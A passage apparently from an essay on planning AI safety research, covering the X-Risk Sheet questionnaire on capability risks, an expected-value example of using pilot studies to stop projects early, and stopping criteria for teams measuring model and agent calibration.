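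For h, the team should report any change in accuracy and say how someone could use the method to build a stronger system. In a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to name a way their own work could hasten dangerous capabilities. They also ask whether the findings are fragile, for example because nobody has shown them on leading models, and invite researchers to say what would change their minds. *Differential acceleration* recommends that teams doing dual-use work let others criticise it heavily and decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings.

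A plan for stopping early can be worth as much as a better estimate. Suppose proposal B's s of 4 is the average of two equally likely values, 7 and 1. If the team always finishes the project, its value is +2.6 when s is 7 and −1 when s is 1, which averages +0.8. If a pilot that takes a quarter of the effort reveals which value is correct, the team can stop when s is 1 and lose only 0.25, raising the average to about +1.2.

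Hathidara's results suggest two problems the pilot should check for. The trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a formula using only step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did in two of three environments. Team B should stop if its scores show only which assignments are hard, or if a similarly simple formula finds as many of the flaws identified by experts as the scores do.

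Team C should stop if models' scores on its new tests merely follow their scores on ordinary calibration tests, or if the developers it hoped to inform say no result would change what they do. If proposal A already has funding, the project should end when a new commercial model matches its calibration and discrimination on the same questions.
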